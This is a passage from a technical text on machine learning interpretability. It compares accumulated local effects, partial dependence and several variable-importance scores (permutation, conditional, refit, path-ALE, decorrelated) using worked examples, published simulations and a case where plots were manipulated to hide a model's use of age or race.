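4. Add up the local effects from the lowest bin to the one that contains x.
5. Subtract a constant so that the curve has a mean of zero over the data.

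Write z₀, z₁, ..., z_K for the bin edges, nₖ for the number of rows in bin k, and cᵢ for the other inputs of row i. Before the last step, the curve is

g(x) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f̂(zₖ, cᵢ) − f̂(zₖ₋₁, cᵢ)]

where the outer sum runs over the bins up to the one containing x, and the inner sum over the rows in bin k.

Each row moves no further than the width of its bin, so with narrow bins the model only makes predictions near the data. Subtracting the predictions also removes the effects of the other inputs. For example, if f̂ = x1 + x2² and a row has x1 = 0.43 and x2 = 0.41, in an x1 bin from 0.4 to 0.5, the predictions at the bin's edges are 0.568 and 0.668. Their difference is 0.1, the width of the bin. Any other value of x2 would give the same difference, so the accumulated curve is a straight line with slope 1, matching the x1 term in f̂.

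Fewer, wider bins move rows further from their observed values, while more, narrower bins leave fewer rows to average in each, which makes the curve noisier. If a variable's categories have no natural order, the analyst has to choose one before the method can take differences between neighbouring categories.

### A corrupted partial dependence curve

Apley and Zhu compared the two methods on this function. They simulated 200 rows along the diagonal x1 = x2, with random scatter (standard deviation 0.05 in each input) and noise-free outcomes. They then fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves. The ALE curves were close to the true line for x1 and the true parabola for x2. The partial dependence curve for x1 was much too high at small values of x1.

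At x1 = 0.2, that curve's average includes artificial rows where x2 is near 0.9. The true outcome there is 0.2 + 0.81 = 1.01. The nearest real rows with a similar x2 have x1 near 0.9 and outcomes around 1.71, so a leaf that covers both groups predicts about 1.71 for the artificial rows too. The curve for x2 was too low at small values because artificial rows with small x2 and large x1 got their predictions from real rows where both were small.

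They then added noise and replaced the tree with a neural network, which they fitted separately to each of 50 simulated datasets. The network's cross-validated R² was between 0.965 and 0.975, close to the best possible value of 0.972. Even so, many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful, while the ALE curves stayed close to the truth in all 50 runs.

With real data the truth is unknown, so the evidence is weaker. Apley and Zhu trained a neural network on 17,393 hours of bike rentals in Washington, and its inputs included both the temperature and the "feels like" temperature. The partial dependence on the "feels like" temperature kept rising above 40°C, but the ALE curve peaked at about 26°C and then fell. Apley and Zhu prefer the ALE curve because it agrees with common sense.

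Someone who wants to know what the network computes could defend the first curve, because partial dependence correctly gives the average of f̂ over the artificial rows. But f̂ is a poor guide to f on those rows, which matters if the plot is meant to describe bike rentals. An auditor checking how software will respond to unusual inputs needs to check the extrapolated predictions too.

### Second-order ALE for heatmaps

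For two inputs, ALE measures how much the effect of one changes across a small step in the other. Take a cell of the heatmap in which x1 runs from a to b and x2 runs from p to q. For a row in this cell, with its other inputs unchanged, the second-order difference is

Δ = [f̂(b, q) − f̂(a, q)] − [f̂(b, p) − f̂(a, p)]

The first bracket is the effect of x1 at the top of the cell, and the second is its effect at the bottom. The full procedure is:

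1. Lay a K × K grid over the two inputs, with its lines at quantiles.
2. Compute Δ for each row at the four corners of its own cell, and average Δ within each cell.
3. For each cell, add up the averages of all cells that are not above it or to its right, including the cell itself.
4. Compute the ALE curve of each input on this accumulated surface, and subtract both curves.
5. Subtract the mean, so that the surface averages zero over the data.

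The last two steps are called double centring. They are needed because the accumulation starts in the bottom left corner, which builds one-input effects into the surface that have nothing to do with f̂. In the running example, f̂ = x1 + 4·x1·x2·x3 with the switch x3 on in 40% of rows. The average Δ is 1.6 times the area of the cell, so with very small cells the accumulated surface is

1.6·(x1 + 1)·(x2 + 1) = 1.6·x1·x2 + 1.6·x1 + 1.6·x2 + 1.6

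Step 4 removes 1.6·x1 and 1.6·x2, and step 5 removes the constant. The pair effect 1.6·x1·x2 remains.

An ALE heatmap for a pair therefore shows only the interaction, not the predictions themselves. If f̂ = g(x1) + h(x2), the two brackets in Δ are equal and the heatmap is blank, however strong the two separate effects are. To show the joint effect, the analyst adds back the average prediction and the two one-input ALE curves.

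In the bike rental model, the interaction between the hour and the weather ranges from −50 to +60 rentals, almost as much as the effect of the weather alone. The interaction heatmap shows higher values around midnight as the weather gets worse. After adding back the separate effects of hour and weather, worse weather reduces rentals at every hour, most of all in the rush hours.

ALE also takes much less computation than partial dependence. For a pair of inputs, it needs four predictions per row regardless of grid size, so 5,000 rows need 20,000 predictions, compared with 2 million for partial dependence on a 20 × 20 grid. On Apley and Zhu's laptop, with 100 bins per input, an ALE heatmap took less than a second and the partial dependence version took about eight minutes.

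### What ALE leaves unsolved

ALE still averages over the undisplayed inputs. In the running example, where the inputs are independent, its curves and pair effects match those of partial dependence, so they don't show the switch either.

ALE has no estimate in a cell without rows either, because there is no Δ to average. The software must leave a gap or fill it by some rule. With strongly correlated inputs, most cells may be empty. For example, when two inputs are near copies of each other, almost all the rows lie close to the diagonal of a 20 × 20 grid, which has 400 cells.

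ALE also cannot correct a model that attributes part of one input's effect to another. For the exaggerated forest, f̂ = (x1 + x2)/2, the ALE curves for x1 and x2 both have a slope of 0.5, as do the partial dependence curves. The true slopes are 1 and 0, but the rows in the narrow band contain little information to separate the two inputs.

Apley and Zhu also warn against reading an ALE curve as the result of holding x1 fixed while x2 moves across its whole range. When the inputs are correlated, most of that path lies outside the data. The curve adds up changes over many short intervals of x2, each calculated from different rows.

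Interactions make the pieces harder to interpret. Suppose f̂ = x1·x2, where both inputs are standard normal with correlation ρ. The results are:

| Term | Partial dependence | ALE |
|---|---|---|
| x1 alone | 0 | ½ρ(x1² − 1) |
| x2 alone | 0 | ½ρ(x2² − 1) |
| Pair | x1·x2 | x1·x2 − ½ρ(x1² + x2²) |

If ρ is large and positive, rows with a high x1 usually have a positive x2, so raising x1 raises their predictions, while rows with a low x1 usually have a negative x2, so raising x1 lowers theirs. The ALE curve is therefore U-shaped, while the partial dependence curve is flat. Apley and Zhu think that neither is clearly better, and that a reader should look at both when the interaction is this strong. The ALE terms and the mean, ρ, sum exactly to x1·x2.

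### Inputs that are independent by design

All these objections to artificial rows assume dependent inputs. In a designed experiment the analyst chooses the input settings, as they do when fitting a surrogate, a regression model that stands in for a slow computer simulation. Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, point out that most surrogates are trained on designs that spread the runs evenly over the input space, with independent inputs. They consider partial dependence and ICE plots well suited to this case but recommend testing for independence first. A later survey, *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), gives similar advice and recommends ALE when the inputs are strongly correlated.

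Even independent inputs can combine in ways that make no physical sense. Saves and colleagues warn that in engineering systems with tightly linked parts, averaging can require a surrogate to make predictions for impossible configurations, so the plot shows the surrogate's errors instead of the physics. Unlike someone working with observational data, an analyst with a simulator can check a doubtful corner of the heatmap with one more run.

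### Rebuilding the model from its curves

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictions They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) tests how much the choice of method matters in practice. It starts from the idea that if a set of curves describes a model, they should let us predict its output. Selbæk and Hammer read each input's effect from its curve, add the effects to the average prediction, and compute the R² of the result against the model's own predictions on held-out rows.

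Selbæk and Hammer compared partial dependence, ALE, SHAP and LIME. SHAP is popular software that computes Shapley scores for each prediction, and LIME fits a small linear model around each row. To get curves from SHAP and LIME, they averaged the scores within 20 bins of each input. They tested the methods on 13 real datasets and nine simulated designs with four kinds of model, each trained on 20 random splits of the data.

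They also proved that if the inputs are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best additive approximation to f̂. Their proof uses the functional ANOVA, in which each centred partial dependence curve is then a main effect and every interaction term is uncorrelated with every function of a single input. An additive formula therefore can't capture any part of the interactions, so the best one is the mean plus the main effects.

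Rescaling the curves therefore can't improve the fit when the inputs are independent. If fitting a multiplier to each curve by least squares does improve the fit on held-out rows, the inputs are probably dependent. The table shows this gain for partial dependence on simulated data, as a percentage of the original R².

| Correlation between inputs | Boosted trees | Random forest | Neural network | Support vector machine |
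|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (five designs) | −0.1 to +0.3 | −4.1 to −1.5 | −0.3 to +0.3 | −0.4 to +0.1 |
| 0.30 | +1.4 | +0.9 | +2.4 | +2.0 |
| 0.60 | +4.8 | +4.1 | +18 | +7.2 |
| 0.85 | +7.1 | +3.9 | +59 | +38 |

The two tree methods are affected far less than the two smooth ones. At a correlation of 0.85, the unscaled curves reproduce the tree models with an R² of about 0.9, but the neural network with only 0.54. Selbæk and Hammer suggest, without having tested it, that this is because a tree's predictions can't leave the range of its leaf values, while a smooth model's can go much further. This fits Hooker and Mentch's description of forests as biased away from the data and networks as erratic there.

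On the real datasets, the average R² values were:

| Curves | SHAP | ALE | Partial dependence | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used as drawn | 0.798 | 0.713 | 0.702 | 0.540 |
| Rescaled by least squares | 0.823 | 0.806 | 0.805 | 0.762 |

SHAP beat partial dependence on 12 of the 13 datasets but lost to it on all five simulated designs with independent inputs, by only 0.005 on average. The ranking therefore depends on whether the inputs are dependent. To check that binning wasn't responsible for SHAP's lead, Selbæk and Hammer binned the model's predictions directly, and this did worse than SHAP, ALE and partial dependence.

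ALE and partial dependence were statistically indistinguishable, which weakens the case for ALE. Selbæk and Hammer tentatively suggest that ALE does better because it avoids extrapolation but does worse where the model contains interactions. Rescaling removes most of SHAP's lead, so the partial dependence curves seem to have roughly the right shapes but the wrong scale.

The test covers only one-input curves, so it offers no direct evidence about heatmaps. It also measures how well the curves reproduce f̂ on rows like the data, and a curve could do well at this and still misstate what happens when one input changes alone. Selbæk and Hammer left out a dataset on which partial dependence failed so badly for one model that it dominated the averages. They acknowledge that this removed the clearest real example of the failure their theory predicts. The averages therefore describe typical cases,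 and an analyst with a smooth model and strongly correlated inputs should expect worse results.

### A test for inflated scores

Some alternatives to permutation importance avoid unrealistic rows, such as redrawing an input only from plausible values or retraining the model without it. They take more computation and lower the scores of correlated inputs, which not everyone wants. Zhu and Apley propose a score built from ALE to avoid lowering them. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) offers a way to check whether permutation importance is good enough.

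Foote and Krizanc's test works for random forests. To predict for a row, each tree uses the training rows in the same leaf, so the distance from the row to those training rows measures how far the forest is extrapolating. Before training, Foote and Krizanc add a column of random numbers, known to be independent of the other inputs. They then shuffle each input in turn, measure the average distance for every row, and compare it with the distance after shuffling the random column. To get a p-value, they randomly swap the two distances within each row many times and count how often the average difference is as extreme as the observed one.

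In a simulation with eight inputs and 500 rows, two inputs were correlated and the rest independent. The p-values for the correlated pair were around 0.0001, and the median p-value of each independent input was above 0.5. The test also flagged two inputs that were the sine and cosine of the same random angle. Their correlation is zero, so a correlation matrix would not have shown their dependence.

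In another simulation, six of the eight inputs formed two correlated groups. Permutation importance ranked the two independent inputs as the least important, while conditional importance ranked them as the most important. The test flagged all six correlated inputs. When Foote and Krizanc lowered the correlation in one group to 0.25, that group's scores were barely inflated and most of its p-values were between 0.3 and 0.8.

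The simulations use conditional importance as the correct answer, so they show that the test detects disagreement between the two scores, but not that the lower score is the right one. The test also breaks down with many inputs, because all distances become similar in high dimensions. With 50 to 150 rows and up to 250 inputs, the p-values of dependent inputs rose until the test could no longer detect them. Foote and Krizanc propose first combining the inputs into a few components, which then have to be interpretable themselves.

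### A model altered only off the data

If a plot depends on predictions for rows that never occur, someone can change the plot by changing only those predictions. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) demonstrated this in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* by training a classifier to tell real rows from unrealistic combinations. Rows classified as real get the original model's prediction, and the others get whatever value brings the partial dependence curve to the desired shape.

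They applied this to a boosted-tree model that predicts claims on about 100,000 French motor insurance policies. Driver age is strongly correlated with years holding a licence. After the change, the partial dependence plots for driver age and car value were nearly flat, although the model still made most of its original predictions for real customers. The same approach flattened the plots for age and race in a model that predicts reoffending, where the correlations with age were much weaker.

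Xin and colleagues ran a simulation with six inputs, in which each pair had a correlation of only 0.3. They flattened the curve of an input that mattered and gave a steep slope to the curve of one that didn't, while about 92% of the predictions on held-out rows stayed the same. The permutation importance of the irrelevant input rose sharply, and that of the flattened input fell relative to the others.

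The attack requires someone who wants to deceive, and an insurer may have a motive. In its guidance, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners in the United States expects insurers that use tree-based models to supply plots of each input's effect, so the company that draws the plots also has an interest in the outcome. Xin and colleagues advise against using partial dependence to show that a model treats people fairly.

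ICE curves revealed the manipulation in the reoffending model because many of them jumped abruptly where the substituted values began. This required plotting every curve, since the 10th and 90th percentile curves alone showed far less of it. ALE should be harder to manipulate in this way because its altered rows stay close to real ones.

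## Should a variable score lower when another can stand in for it?

Scores that avoid unrealistic rows are usually lower for correlated inputs than scores that use such rows. Statisticians disagree about whether this corrects an error or introduces a new one. Better models would not resolve the disagreement, because the two kinds of score differ even for a model that is perfect everywhere, including far from the data.

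### One function, three scores

Suppose that f = X1 + X2, that both inputs are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, that the outcomes have no noise, and that a model has learned f exactly. There are three ways to take X1 away from the model:

- **Shuffle X1.** The error on each row is the difference between two independent draws of X1. Each draw has variance 1, so the average squared error rises from 0 to 2.
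- **Redraw X1 given X2.** For a known X2, X1 is normal with mean 0.9·X2 and variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The original and the redrawn value are independent draws from this narrower distribution, so the average squared error rises to 2 × 0.19 = 0.38.
- **Refit without X1.** The best guess at X1 is now 0.9·X2, so the new model is 1.9·X2. It misses by X1 − 0.9·X2, and the average square of this miss is 0.19.

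Conditional importance is twice refit importance because the redrawn value scatters around 0.9·X2, while the refitted model in effect uses 0.9·X2 itself. Hooker and Mentch prove that the factor of two holds approximately for any least-squares linear model whose inputs depend linearly on one another.

The scores for X1 change with the correlation as follows:

| Correlation | Shuffle X1 | Redraw X1 given X2 | Refit without X1 | Refit without X1 and X2 |
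|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 3.98 |

At a correlation of 0.9, losing both inputs costs ten times as much as the two separate refit scores add up to.

The choice of score also affects rankings. If the model also has an input X3, independent of the others, with a coefficient of 0.5, shuffling gives X3 a score of 0.5, a quarter of X1's. Redrawing also gives X3 0.5, and refitting gives it 0.25. Both of these methods rank X3 above X1, although a unit rise in X1 changes the prediction twice as much as a unit rise in X3.

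### The case for measuring what an input adds

In *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) argue for conditional scores with an example from surgery. Hospitals with more complications also have more deaths, but the correlation disappears among patients who are equally ill. A model that already has the severity of illness gains little or nothing from the complication rate. Shuffling the complication rate breaks its links with both deaths and severity, and either break can produce a high score. Strobl and colleagues consider only the link with the outcome interesting.

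Their method for random forests shuffles an input only among rows that are similar in the inputs correlated with it:

1. For each tree, compute the accuracy on its out-of-bag rows.
2. Choose the inputs to hold roughly fixed, for example all those whose correlation with xⱼ is at least 0.2.
3. Collect the thresholds at which the tree splits on those inputs, and extend each threshold across the whole input space. Together they form a grid of cells.
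4. Shuffle xⱼ among the rows within each cell, and compute the accuracy again.
5. Average the loss of accuracy over the trees.

Strobl and colleagues compared ordinary shuffling with conditional scores on 500 simulated datasets in which the true function was linear in twelve inputs. Four inputs had correlations of 0.9 with one another and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. Four independent inputs had the same coefficients with the sign reversed, and the other four had no effect. Ordinary shuffling greatly exaggerated the importance of the correlated inputs. The conditional scores of the two correlated inputs with a coefficient of 5 were almost equal to those of their independent counterparts, which Strobl and colleagues count as a success.

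An exact conditional score would not have produced that result. The other three correlated inputs explain 87% of the variance of x1, so for the true function the conditional importance of x1 is only 13% of that of an independent input with a coefficient of the same size. The grid probably holds the other inputs only loosely fixed, and the forest also tends to split on correlated inputs. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* reports the opposite pattern in some settings with larger trees, where independent inputs score above correlated ones of equal strength. It concludes that neither the ordinary nor the conditional scores match the function that generated the data. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, make a threshold in the algorithm adjustable, so that the score can be moved towards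 the ordinary or the conditional extreme. Analysts who use this method therefore have to choose how conditional the score should be.

Refit importance needs no grid. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2017), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, call their version leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO:

1. Split the rows at random into two halves.
2. Train the model on one half with all the inputs.
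3. Train it again on the same rows without xⱼ.
4. For each row in the other half, subtract the full model's absolute error from the reduced model's.
5. Take the mean or median of these differences, and test whether it is above zero.

Each row gives one difference, so standard tests apply with very few assumptions about the data or the model. Lei and colleagues tried LOCO on 200 rows with 500 inputs, only five of which mattered. The lasso, a linear regression that sets most coefficients to zero, kept 17 inputs, including those five. The LOCO intervals for the five were well above zero, while those for the other twelve were around zero. This shows that LOCO can screen out noise, but the inputs were independent, so the test doesn't show how LOCO handles correlated inputs.

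LOCO evaluates both models only on real rows, so it avoids extrapolation, but it needs one extra training run per input. Hooker and Mentch (revised with Zhou, 2021) also consider shuffling the column and then retraining, which keeps the number of inputs the same and makes the two models easier to compare. In their simulations, conditional redrawing, dropping the column, and retraining after shuffling or redrawing it all ranked the inputs in nearly the same order.

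They also ranked the 14 inputs of a forest that predicts hourly bike rentals. Temperature ranked high on ordinary out-of-bag importance but low after they shuffled its values and retrained the forest, presumably because the "feels like" temperature can replace it. An analyst who kept only the inputs with high out-of-bag scores might have kept temperature and dropped the year, losing information that no other input supplies.

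The last column of the table above shows the weakness of refitting. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) objects that LOCO measures only the part of an input's contribution that is independent of the other inputs, and misses the value of the group. Hooker and Mentch advise removing pairs of inputs together and retraining, because single-input scores don't give the joint result. With 20 inputs, testing every pair takes 190 more training runs.

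### The case against deflated scores

Zhu and Apley consider underestimating a correlated input's importance as serious as extrapolating. Their main objection is that an input with a small coefficient can outrank two with large ones, as shown above. They also point out that a correlation in the training data may not last. If an engineer can later control X1 and X2 separately, each will move the outcome by its full coefficient.

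A further problem with Shapley scores that average over plausible values of the missing inputs is that they can give credit to an input the model never uses. Suppose the model is f̂ = X1, which ignores X2, and the two inputs have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging the squared Shapley values gives X1 a score of 0.39 and X2 a score of 0.20, about half as much.

Zhu and Apley list seven properties that a score should have:

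- It takes a reasonable amount of computation.
- It doesn't require extrapolation.
- An input that is absent from the model scores zero.
- There is a main-effect score and a total score. The total is never smaller, and the two are equal only if the input has no interactions.
- If the model is additive in xⱼ, so that f̂ = g(xⱼ) + h(the other inputs), the score depends only on g, for example as its variance.
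- It doesn't require refitting the model or fitting a substitute for it.
- It doesn't require a model of how the inputs are distributed.

They leave out a property many people want, that the scores add up to the variance of the predictions. If f = X1 + X2, where each input has variance 1 and their correlation is −0.9, that variance is only 0.2. Each input would then get 0.1, even though changing either one moves the prediction as much as it would if they were uncorrelated.

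The fifth property largely assumes that the answer is no, because in an additive model a score that depends only on g can't fall when another input becomes a closer copy of xⱼ. Someone who wants to know what xⱼ adds beyond the other inputs would reject both the fifth and sixth properties.

### Path-ALE scores

Zhu and Apley's own score has all seven properties. It starts from the same local changes as an ALE curve, one for each row. Averaging them within each bin, as ALE does, hides interactions, so the path-ALE score keeps them separate:

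1. Take one change from each bin and add them up from left to right. This gives one curve, or path, over the whole range of xⱼ.
2. Repeat until every row has contributed to a path. With 5,000 rows in 100 bins, there are 50 paths.
3. Shift the paths so that they all equal zero at one value of xⱼ, usually close to its mean.
4. Compute the variance of the paths' heights over all paths and all observed values of xⱼ.

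If xⱼ interacts with nothing, the paths coincide and the score is the variance of the ALE curve. Interactions spread the paths apart and raise the score. In the running example, with narrow bins, x1 scores 1.04 and x2 scores 0.71, the same as their total indices. The difference between 0.71 and x2's main-effect score of zero reveals the interaction.

The score depends on which changes share a path. One rule joins the smallest change from every bin into one path, the second smallest into another, and so on. This works for smooth models, but a forest's predictions jump, so chance low values end up together on some paths and chance high values on others, which inflates the score. Another rule joins rows that resemble each other. It splits the rows of every bin in two at the median of the same input, choosing the input for which the average change differs most between the halves, and repeats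 this until each part holds one row per bin. For an irrelevant input in a forest, this rule cut the score from 0.213 to 0.041.

In one simulation, Zhu and Apley reused the test in which 200 rows lie along the diagonal and the true function is x1 + x2², training a neural network on each of 100 datasets. The two terms have almost the same variance, so x1 and x2 should score about the same. On average, every method came close to this, but relative to their means, the permutation and Shapley scores varied two to four times as much between datasets as the ALE scores did. In the worst case for Shapley scores, x1 scored 0.689 and x2 scored 0.005. In the worst case for path-ALE, they scored 0.202 and 0.379.

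Another simulation had 10,000 rows and four inputs, with a correlation of 0.9 between x2 and x3. The response had four terms of equal variance, one each for x1, x2 and x3 and one for the interaction between x1 and x2. It did not depend on x4. All three models had a cross-validated R² of about 0.97. The table gives the square roots of the scores, with those for permutation also divided by √2 to put them on the same scale.

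| Model | Path-ALE: x1 | x2 | x3 | Permutation: x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.15 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.15 |
| Neural network | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.14 | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.12 |
| Boosted trees | 1.65 | 1.56 | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.44 | 1.25 |
| Random forest | 1.69 | 1.65 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.32 | 1.42 |

For the neural network, the two scores agreed and both were right. For the forest, shuffling ranked x3 above x2, and the out-of-bag score for x1 was more than eight times the score for x2 or x3. The path-ALE scores were nearly the same for all three models. They took 2 to 3 seconds per input, compared with 10 seconds to a minute for 50 shuffles and 12 to 40 minutes for Shapley scores.

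These results are good evidence that path-ALE is more reliable than shuffling at estimating the same quantity. They don't show that this quantity is the right measure of importance, because Zhu and Apley treated the variance of each input's terms as the true importance and excluded conditional scores from the simulations as unsuitable.

### Redrawing inputs through a Gaussian transformation

Borgonovo and colleagues have the opposite goal. They want to measure the unique information in an input, so they need a realistic way to redraw it. An older approach, from Fisher and colleagues, predicts xⱼ from the other inputs, shuffles the residuals (actual minus predicted values) and adds them back to the predictions. This keeps most new rows near the data. But if the inputs are uniform on [0, 1], adding a large positive residual to a prediction near 1 gives an impossible value above 1.

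Their fix is to transform the inputs first:

1. Replace each value of each input by the standard normal value at the same quantile, so that the median becomes 0 and the 97.5th percentile becomes 1.96.
2. Predict the transformed xⱼ from the other transformed inputs, and compute the residuals.
3. Shuffle the residuals among the rows and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results to the original scale by reversing step 1.

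The new values stay within the observed range because step 4 returns a quantile of the real data. A second version replaces steps 2 and 3 with Gaussian knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the inputs built to have the same dependence on one another as the originals.

Borgonovo and colleagues prove that both versions produce rows with the right distribution if the inputs follow a Gaussian copula, which means that the transformed inputs are jointly normal. Real inputs may not follow one. One counterexample is the sine and cosine of a random angle, the pair that Foote and Krizanc used. For any cosine, the sine is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the best prediction of the sine is zero. The residual is then the sine itself, so shuffling residuals is the same as ordinary shuffling and produces the same impossible rows.

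They tested the methods on Hooker and Mentch's ten-input function, with 2,000 rows and 50 repetitions. For the true function, the conditional importance of x1 and x2 falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when their correlation rises from 0 to 0.9. Both new methods came close to these values for a linear regression and a neural network. Their estimates varied more for a random forest, which also fitted less well (an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.99).

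x1 scores 0.033 and ranks below x7, which scores 0.044 with half the coefficient. Hooker and Mentch judged shuffling against the order of the coefficients, but the scores they recommend instead also depart from that order, in the opposite direction. A method can therefore pass or fail the benchmark depending on whether the tester treats the coefficients or the recommended scores as correct.

Borgonovo and colleagues also built two scores from ALE. One averages the squared changes across bins, and its values depend on bin width. The other averages squared slopes. At a correlation of 0.9, it gave x1 and x2 the same score as x3, x4 and x5, which have the same coefficient, and this is the correct result by Zhu and Apley's standard. Borgonovo and colleagues note that this ranking looks the same as if the inputs were uncorrelated. They recommend the ALE scores as a low-computation way to avoid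 overlooking an input that matters.

In a linear regression with pairwise interactions on the Boston housing data, shuffling gave the variable ZN, which records land zoned for large lots, an absurd permutation importance of about 220, more than twice the variance of house prices (84). Shuffling residuals reduced this to 0.72, and knockoffs reduced it to 54. Residual shuffling and knockoffs estimate the same quantity under a Gaussian copula, so a 75-fold difference suggests that the assumption fails here or that at least one of them works badly.

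### Decorrelated importance

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, give a different reason for not lowering the score of a correlated input. In a linear regression, correlation between two inputs makes their coefficients harder to estimate, which widens the confidence intervals, but it doesn't change the true coefficients. LOCO depends on both the coefficient and the correlation, since for a linear true function it equals β² times the variance of X that remains once the other inputs are known. Correlation therefore lowers the score, an effect they call "correlation bias".

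Their alternative is the value that LOCO would take if X were independent of the other inputs Z, with the true function unchanged:

ψ₀ = E[(f(X, Z) − f₀(Z))²]

Here X and Z are independent draws, and f₀(z) is the average of f(X, z) over all values of X. For f = X1 + X2, the decorrelated importance of X1 is 1 whatever the correlation between X1 and X2. Borgonovo and colleagues show that permutation importance is twice the decorrelated importance when the model is perfect and the loss is squared error.

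ψ₀ is hard to estimate because it depends on f at combinations of inputs that are rare in the data. In four simulated examples with 10,000 rows each, confidence intervals built with random forests contained the true value in 75%, 0%, 21% and 5% of 100 runs. Verdinelli and Wasserman got better results by assuming that the outcome is linear in X, or in a few powers of X, with coefficients that can change with Z. With additive models for the remaining parts, the intervals contained the true value in 85% to 98% of runs. This assumption makes up for the missing data, so the intervals may be unreliable if the assumption is wrong.

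If X is an exact copy of another input, the interval for ψ₀ is infinitely wide, which Verdinelli and Wasserman consider the right answer. Their follow-up, *Feature Importance* (2023), calls the importance of such an input "not identified". LOCO, by contrast, gives it a precise score of zero, and a Shapley score splits β² equally among the copies.

### The model's use of an input and the data's need for it

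Two questions lie behind most of this dispute. One is how the fitted model f̂ uses an input, and the other is what information the input carries about the outcome that the other inputs don't. In the example f = X1 + X2 with a perfect model, it is hard to see that these are different questions, because the model and the truth are the same. The exaggerated forest from the previous section separates them. The true outcome is X1, X2 is a near copy with a correlation of 0.9, and the forest predicts f̂ = (X1 + X2)/2. With standard normal inputs and noise-free outcomes, the scores are:

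| Score | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Path-ALE | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Conditional importance | 0.19 | 0 |
| Refit importance | 0.14 | −0.05 |
| Decorrelated importance of the true function | 1 | 0 |

Path-ALE gives the inputs equal scores because the forest weights them equally. Conditional importance gives X2 a score of zero because redrawing X2 from plausible values does not change the forest's accuracy. The refit score of X2 is negative because a forest without X2 would split only on X1 and predict better.

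All these numbers are correct. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) derives how correlation affects LOCO and permutation importance, and explicitly takes no position on which notion of importance is better. A letter on random forest terminology, *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases*, calls a high score for a merely correlated input "not outright wrong", but adds that people used to regression coefficients may not expect it.

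The choice should depend on how the score will be used. A hospital that wants to stop paying for a blood test needs the refit importance of that test. If it may drop several tests, it needs their joint refit importance, because two near-duplicates may each score close to zero even though predictions would be much worse without both. A researcher who wants to know whether a new measurement contains information that the existing ones lack also needs a refit or conditional score.

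An auditor reporting what drives a deployed model's predictions needs a score for f̂, such as path-ALE. A refit score would describe a different model. For instance, an applicant's age may get a low refit score because another input could replace it, even though the deployed model relies heavily on age.

Ordinary shuffling is also the right method for judging how much harm it would do if a sensor broke and sent random readings while the other sensors kept working. The model would then face the same unrealistic rows that shuffling creates, so its errors on those rows are part of the risk. A score that avoids extrapolation would understate the damage.

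### Why none of these scores is a causal effect

Zhu and Apley illustrate the problem with scurvy. A regression of scurvy on citrus consumption would give citrus a high score. That score is misleading about boiled citrus juice, which didn't protect sailors because boiling destroys the vitamin C. If the data also included vitamin C intake, an accurate model would use that instead, and citrus would score close to zero on every measure. This is misleading too, because fresh citrus does prevent scurvy by supplying vitamin C.

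Verdinelli and Wasserman give a formula for a causal importance score. If the other inputs Z include everything that influences both X and the outcome, the average of f(x, Z) over the distribution of Z is the mean outcome if X were set to x for everyone. This average is the partial dependence of the true function, and its variance over X is the importance score. The formula also requires that X affects none of the inputs in Z (citrus, for example, affects vitamin C) and that the data contain enough cases of each x at each z to estimate f there. Predictions alone can't establish the first two conditions, which depend on how the data were produced, so an analyst has to argue for them from subject knowledge or run an experiment.

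## What a surface shows when the model has not learned an interaction

Every score and surface so far describes the fitted model f̂. If training missed an interaction that exists in the true function f, even an exact heatmap of f̂ gives a wrong picture of f. In the running example, changing the held values revealed the interaction that the default slice hid, but no choice of held values will reveal an interaction that f̂ doesn't contain.

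### Three incomplete fits

Suppose f = 10·x1 + 5·x2 + 2·x1·x2, with both inputs independent and uniform on [−1, 1]. The three terms have variances of 33.3, 8.3 and 0.44, so the best additive model, 10·x1 + 5·x2, reaches an R² of 0.989 on noise-free outcomes. The slope of f in x1 runs from 8 at x2 = −1 to 12 at x2 = 1, and its slope in x2 runs from 3 at x1 = −1 to 7 at x1 = 1. The additive model's heatmap hides this interaction because its contours are straight and parallel. At the corners the heatmap is off by 2, on a scale that spans 30. This error hardly matters for predicting the outcome, but it matters more for deciding whether to raise x2 when x1 is at its lowest, where the heatmap shows a gain of 5 per unit and the true gain is 3.

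In the running example, f = x1 + 4·x1·x2·x3, and the switch x3 is on in 40% of rows. If the model ignores x3, its best prediction from x1 and x2 averages over the switch, which gives f̂ = x1 + 1.6·x1·x2. Software will still draw one heatmap labelled x3 = 0 and another labelled x3 = 1, but the two will be identical. Both will show an interaction between x1 and x2 with a coefficient of 1.6, while the true coefficient is 0 when x3 = 0 and 4 when x3 = 1.

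Now suppose the model learned only x1. Its heatmap at x3 = 0 is exactly right, but only because the interaction it missed happens to be zero there. The table compares both models with a perfect one. The last three columns give the average squared difference between corresponding surfaces of f̂ and f over x1 and x2.

| Fitted model | R² | Slice at x3 = 0 | Slice at x3 = 1 | Averaged surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
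| x1 + 4·x1·x2·x3 (perfect) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 + 1.6·x1·x2 (ignores x3) | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0 |
| x1 | 0.32 | 0 | 1.78 | 0.28 |

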